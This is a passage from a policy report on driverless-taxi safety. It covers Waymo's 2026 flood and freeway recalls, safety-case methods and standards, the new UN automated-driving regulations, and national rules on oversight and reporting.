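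Two problems that led to recalls in 2026 did not show up in injury figures. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. The software could slow the car for standing water and then still drive into it, according to NHTSA, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

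Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on the day of the second incident, then recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles while it worked on a full remedy. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the first restrictions were not enough.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In spring 2026, its cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped using freeways in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July.

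The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

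On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department noted that the new incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering closed freeway lanes, which Rivers says affects 4,488 vehicles. The remedy was still in development at the end of the month, so Waymo has excluded freeways from the cars' operational design domain for now.

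None of these freeway incidents caused a collision, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway. The DMV could restrict the cars only because it considered dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. As with the school buses, there is no public count of the closed lanes the cars passed correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Human drivers rarely forget an officer they can no longer see, so a fleet can be much safer than people on average and still fail at something most people find easy.

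### Attacks, shared faults and oversight

The confidence intervals for Waymo's crashes assume that one crash does not make another more likely. This is reasonable for ordinary crashes spread over several cities, but cars with the same software can all fail for the same reason. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have about two serious-injury crashes a year at its current rate, compared with about 44 for human drivers over the same distance. If a faulty update caused 100 such crashes in a single day once every 20 years, the long-run average would rise to about seven a year, but the danger would not appear in a typical year's statistics.

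The rate of coordinated attacks is even harder to estimate. If a fleet operates for six years without one, the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for deaths rules out only a rate above about one attack every two years. That limit also assumes a steady rate of attacks, but an attacker may wait until the fleet is larger or until someone finds a weakness, so a long period without an attack is weak evidence about the next year.

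Crash rates also measure the car and its remote staff together. A low rate could mean that assistants give good answers, that cars seldom need them, or that wrong answers have not yet led to a collision. In Austin, the assistant's wrong answer about the school bus hurt nobody, and a taxi that delays an ambulance doesn't add to the crash count unless there is also a collision. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but judging the oversight itself requires data on how often assistants answer wrongly and how long cars wait for them, including on the worst days.

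## Safety cases and the rules that require them

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator deciding whether to permit a driverless taxi cannot simply add up the evidence, because the results cover different things. A crash rate covers the miles a fleet has already driven, a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, and an attack test may show only that a car missed one altered sign.

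Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. In a safety case for an autonomous vehicle, the argument starts with a top claim about the whole vehicle and its operational design domain. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. At every division, the developer must also explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them.

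### A taxi in the rain

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city district, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain. The top claim in its safety case is that the taxis are acceptably safe under these conditions.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The taxi can stop within 30 metres when a pedestrian steps out | Stopping-distance formula, timing logs, brake tests |
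| It detects pedestrians early enough to do so | Recorded encounters, track tests with dummies |
| After a fault, it reaches a safe stop | Tests with deliberately disabled parts, model checking |
| Attackers cannot easily make it drive dangerously | Adaptive attacks on the complete car |
| It stays safe while waiting for remote staff, and after a wrong answer | Staff trials, a simulated power cut |
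| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Fleet records, limits at which it withdraws the cars |

The first sub-claim alone needs three kinds of evidence. The formula comes from mathematics, the half-second response time from the car's logs, and the braking rate of 6 metres per second squared from track tests. Together they give the 23-metre stopping distance calculated earlier.

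A reviewer then notices that the engineers tested the brakes only on dry asphalt. On a wet road with worn tyres, the taxi might decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared and need 31 metres to stop. This doubt defeats the sub-claim and therefore the top claim, even though the formula and the test results are correct. The brake engineers and the people who defined the operating conditions had made different assumptions about the weather.

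The company could exclude rain, or it could limit the taxi to 45 km/h on wet roads, which reduces the stopping distance to 26 metres. The lower limit requires new evidence: brake tests on wet asphalt with the most worn tyres the company allows, and proof that the taxi can recognise a wet road. A rain sensor is not enough, because roads stay wet after the rain stops. It would be safer to make 45 km/h the normal limit and allow 50 km/h only when the taxi has good evidence that the road is dry.

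Small doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the six, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%, or 6% if it is 99% confident in each. Fleet data can test the top claim directly, but only after the cars have driven many miles.

### Checking the argument

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address or show to be irrelevant. The lists cover maintenance, passengers and foreseeable misuse as well as the driving software. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular tests.

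UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. In the taxi example, a wet-road emergency stop at less than 4 metres per second squared would count against the first sub-claim even if nobody was near the car, so the company could act before anyone got hurt.

A developer can work through every list and still write an argument whose conclusion does not follow. Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, focuses on this problem. Developers build the argument from a few standard kinds of step and justify each one. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, such as the wet road. They must refute each defeater, repair the argument, or accept the remaining doubt and assess its consequences. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

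Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to weigh evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. A thousand stops on dry asphalt would look the same whether the taxi braked well or badly in the wet, so they are not evidence about wet roads. The method's main limit is that people can record only the doubts they think of. Cruise's staff considered a crash like the one in San Francisco unrealistic to plan for.

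### Four standards and the gaps between them

Car makers divide most of the detailed safety work among four international standards, roughly by the origin of the hazard.

| Standard | Covers | A question about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | What happens if the brake computer crashes? |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Inadequate performance with nothing broken, and foreseeable misuse | Can spray from a lorry hide a pedestrian? |
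| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on the vehicle's electronics and data | Can an intruder change the stored speed limit? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI components, including those caused by training data | Did the training images include enough people with umbrellas? |

This division of responsibilities doesn't make clear who should handle a sticker placed on a stop sign to fool the car. ISO 21448 excludes security threats, and engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 mainly look for ways into the car's electronics, which the sticker doesn't touch. The safety and security teams could each reasonably leave the problem to the other. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the AI team reasons to study such inputs, but someone still has to test whether the whole car stops at the sign.

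Teams that apply the standards separately can also miss combinations of problems. The fault team may assume the camera works, and the security team may assume the backup computer works, so neither examines a blinded camera during a computer failure. A change that satisfies one standard can invalidate evidence for another, for example if retraining a network to resist attacks makes it worse at detecting children. None of the four standards determines how many remote assistants a fleet needs during a power cut.

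BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* is broader. It covers Level 3 and 4 systems from design to the period after deployment and outlines cybersecurity considerations, but it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out. A safety case can close these gaps only if one team is responsible for the top claim and has the authority to question every other claim.

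### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two regulations built around the safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries can adopt into their own law. Both cover systems from Level 3 upwards, and their drafters aimed to give them the same technical requirements.

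The two instruments rely more on the manufacturer's management, safety case and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The same page lists late changes to the provisions on fallback and data recording, so the final wording on those points may differ from the January 2026 draft.

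A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds and controls risks throughout the life of its vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* confirms that the adopted rules require audits of this system. According to comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, the January draft also required manufacturers to manage safety requirements through their supply chains. That would address a problem in the trial of the braking prototype SMIRK, where the imaginary supplier left questions about the driver to the car maker. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have authorities verify that a company's safety policy describes how it involves its staff in a safety culture, without which Uber's phone policy achieved little.

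The safety case must show, with claims, arguments and evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The draft did include absolute requirements, such as a rule that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The Alliance considers this rule unachievable because sensors can be blocked and vehicles need distance to stop. It prefers the general standard of no unreasonable risk, which is more realistic but leaves the regulator to decide which risks are reasonable.

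Manufacturers have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that their test methods are credible. The draft requirements on simulation also covered the qualifications of the staff who run it, which the Alliance calls too prescriptive. Some scrutiny of simulators is necessary because there is little evidence that simulated attacks match real ones.

The guidance on human participants is mixed. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs states that manufacturers should not test only engineers, and encourages them to justify the number of participants. Another, on testing the fallback response, removed its references to user numbers and statistical methods. If one driver in 100 could not take over in time, a trial with 50 people would have a 61% chance of finding no failure. A trial would need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%.

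### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Under both instruments, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Waymo's fleet statistics don't directly show whether its cars meet this benchmark, because they compare its cars with all drivers, not only careful ones. The Alliance objects that nobody can yet measure the benchmark.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, using a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or a combination of the two. The proposal does not favour any of these options.

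The choice of reference driver can change the result. The UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping includes a reference driver for cases in which another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared after a further 0.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, this driver would need 33 metres to stop. If the pedestrian stepped out 30 metres ahead, the driver would hit them at about 23 km/h, so a car could match this driver and still hit the pedestrian.

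A behaviour-based test could also cover the seconds before the pedestrian appears. Near a school bus, a careful driver would already have slowed down. Comparing the car with a reference driver who starts at the same speed doesn't test whether that speed was sensible, so a manufacturer should justify the approach speed separately.

### Fallback, users and remote staff

The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, if the fallback user is unavailable or fails to respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition". This is the UN's term for roughly what this report calls a minimal risk condition.

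The January draft also required a vehicle to stay in place after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Cruise crash showed the need for this kind of rule. The Alliance objects that such agents may be slow to arrive in some places, so the rule needs a safe way for someone to release the car sooner.

For features with a fallback user, the draft required the car to keep checking that the user was awake and correctly seated. Before handing over control, the car also had to establish that the user was "suitably engaged", partly from where the user was looking. But the test-track experiments showed that looking at an obstacle does not ensure a response. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council therefore proposed also requiring users to demonstrate an appropriate response, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

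The same group wants the car to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely. Wang and Zhou's recordings support this idea, because the danger often peaked about a second after the system switched off. But a car that takes control back can also override a driver who has seen something it missed, so the proposal needs testing with both driver errors and system errors.

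Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits to users. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, notes that a vehicle's ability to drive does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to use it safely. Drivers' behaviour on the test track showed that explanations alone are a weak safeguard.

The largest omission is remote assistance, which the drafting group listed among the subjects that the first version did not address. In October 2026 Britain suggested separate definitions for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also raised the possibility of requirements for how a system behaves when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened in Waymo's blackout in San Francisco. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers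 prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. If both ideas become requirements, a company could no longer assess one car and assume that a thousand would be as safe.

The rules for single learned models are also unsettled. Japan has proposed reviewing whether these models need their own provisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain the models' decisions.

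### Monitoring after approval

According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a lawyer's summary of the adopted framework, duties after approval include recording safety-relevant data, monitoring the vehicles in use and reporting incidents and system failures to the authorities.

The draft thresholds for reporting incidents included injuries that need medical attention and damage that needs a tow truck. The Alliance considers both too broad. It is right about towing, which Jang found to be a poor sign of severity for driverless cars. The Alliance prefers the existing American thresholds, which would save companies work, but authorities still wouldn't know how many school buses or closed lanes the cars pass correctly.

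Near misses can provide earlier warnings than crashes. In a European Commission presentation, researchers tested warning measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for finding cases to study but would produce many false alarms in a fleet that rarely crashes.

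Monitoring also has to account for software changes. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new version of a regulated system, which must be validated and assessed again before a controlled update. The nightly retraining imagined for SMIRK would therefore be impractical in approved cars.

### Which countries the rules can bind

The two instruments belong to separate treaties, from 1958 and 1998, and many countries have joined both. The table shows the main route in each place.

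| Country or bloc | Main instrument | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain | Regulation No. 185 | Binding on parties that apply it, and each recognises the others' approvals |
| Australia | Regulation No. 185 | Can apply it, but does not issue type approvals |
| United States, Canada, China | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Each decides through its own procedure whether and how to adopt it |

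Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), parties have six months from 30 July to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month. It will do so at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. An individual party can still opt out by notifying the UN that it disagrees with the regulation or will not apply it on that date. Within the EU, UN regulations can become either type-approval requirements or alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

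The global technical regulation took effect as a template on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain among the twelve parties that voted for it; three abstained. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin its domestic process and to give written reasons if it cannot incorporate the text. The United States' vote therefore does not oblige it to change its law, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly will not copy the UN text.

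### National rules on oversight

National laws go further than the UN instruments in deciding who must supervise a vehicle and who answers for its driving.

| Place | Who oversees the vehicle | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technical supervisor outside the vehicle | Law in force since 2021 |
| Britain | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator if there is none | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules in preparation |
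| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee high-risk AI | Oversight article does not apply directly to vehicles |
| United States | No federal rule for driverless cars | Voluntary guidance in preparation |
| China | A fallback user at Level 3 | Mandatory standard from July 2027 |

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle must propose manoeuvres to its technical supervisor and supply the information needed to judge them. It must also refuse an instruction that would endanger people and reach a minimal risk condition instead. The supervisor therefore never has to catch an emergency in time. But the refusal rule protects people only from dangers the vehicle can detect, so it might not have stopped the Waymo car in Austin after the remote agent answered wrongly about the school bus. The law sets no fixed limit on how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee, so an operator has to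 show that its staffing is adequate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for the driving to an authorised company. A user-in-charge must take over after a valid request, but is otherwise immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This immunity fits the evidence that people cannot reliably correct a car at a few seconds' notice. The car's driving is judged against that of a careful and competent human driver. According to the table of contents of a Scottish Law Commission report, the alternatives included a driver who causes no at-fault accidents and an average human driver, and some consultees thought all three standards too low. Gardner expects international standards to inform the technical requirements, while British law governs authorisation, operators and vehicles in use.

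Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, resist over-reliance on it, override it and stop it safely. The Act exempts AI covered by EU vehicle approval law from most of its direct obligations, including this article, but the European Commission must take the article into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This avoids requiring a stop button that could halt a car in a motorway lane, but it also leaves passengers without oversight rights until vehicle law provides them. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

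### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving systems. Federal standards must be objective, so it is hard to turn a safety case into one. The Alliance suggests that a separate documentation rule would be more suitable, with audits after deployment instead of approval beforehand. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, while states decide who may operate on their roads, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

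On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which it plans to publish in chapters. Possible subjects include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. Until such a law passes, it depends largely on the state whether a company must present any safety argument before starting a driverless service.

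China voted for the UN template and has since written binding rules. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that the new standard replaces a recommended one from 2024. It takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. According to TechNode, it covers the driving itself, safety assurance, notices to users and remote assistance.

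The Chinese standard specifies the fallback if the user of a Level 3 system fails to take over. The car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop safely at the roadside, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user must be able to intervene during the manoeuvre. Such rules are easier to test than a general claim of safety, but they cover only the failures their drafters foresaw. China's approach combines specific rules with a general safety claim, since its representative described the national rules as based on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to a record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

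### When the manufacturer writes its own case

The main objection to safety cases is that the company with most to gain from approval chooses the claims, the evidence and the doubts it records. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that caused the accident. An independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

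Supporters of the UN approach reply that authorities will audit the company, assess its safety case and compare its claims with what happens on the road. A company also knows its own system better than any official does, so only the company can realistically write the case. This reply is convincing if the checks are strong, but the January draft left important parts of them open. According to the Alliance, it did not specify whether the independent reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications auditors needed or how often they should visit. The draft also made confirmatory tests by the authorities optional. The Alliance argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. It uses this to argue against approval before sale, but it is equally a reason to train more assessors.

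Reporting has a similar weakness, because the company usually holds the data and can be punished for an omission only if someone discovers it. Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the company had admitted to filing a false report and would pay a $500,000 fine. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

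The Alliance also warns that American courts could treat a company's recorded doubts as admissions of fault. If so, the company's lawyers may prefer a safety case with few recorded doubts, which is the opposite of what Assurance 2.0 requires. Legal protection for honest internal analysis could help, provided it does not hide crash data from investigators and injured people.

The most convincing checks use evidence that the manufacturer did not select. Auditors can keep their test scenarios secret, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues proposed, and authorities can read the vehicle's recorder themselves. People outside the industry also notice failures. In Austin, the school district was still counting school bus violations after Waymo had finished the update meant to end them. If a regulator had tied Waymo's claim about school buses to a limit on such violations, it could have required the company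 to withdraw the claim and keep its cars away from school routes until it had corrected its safety argument.
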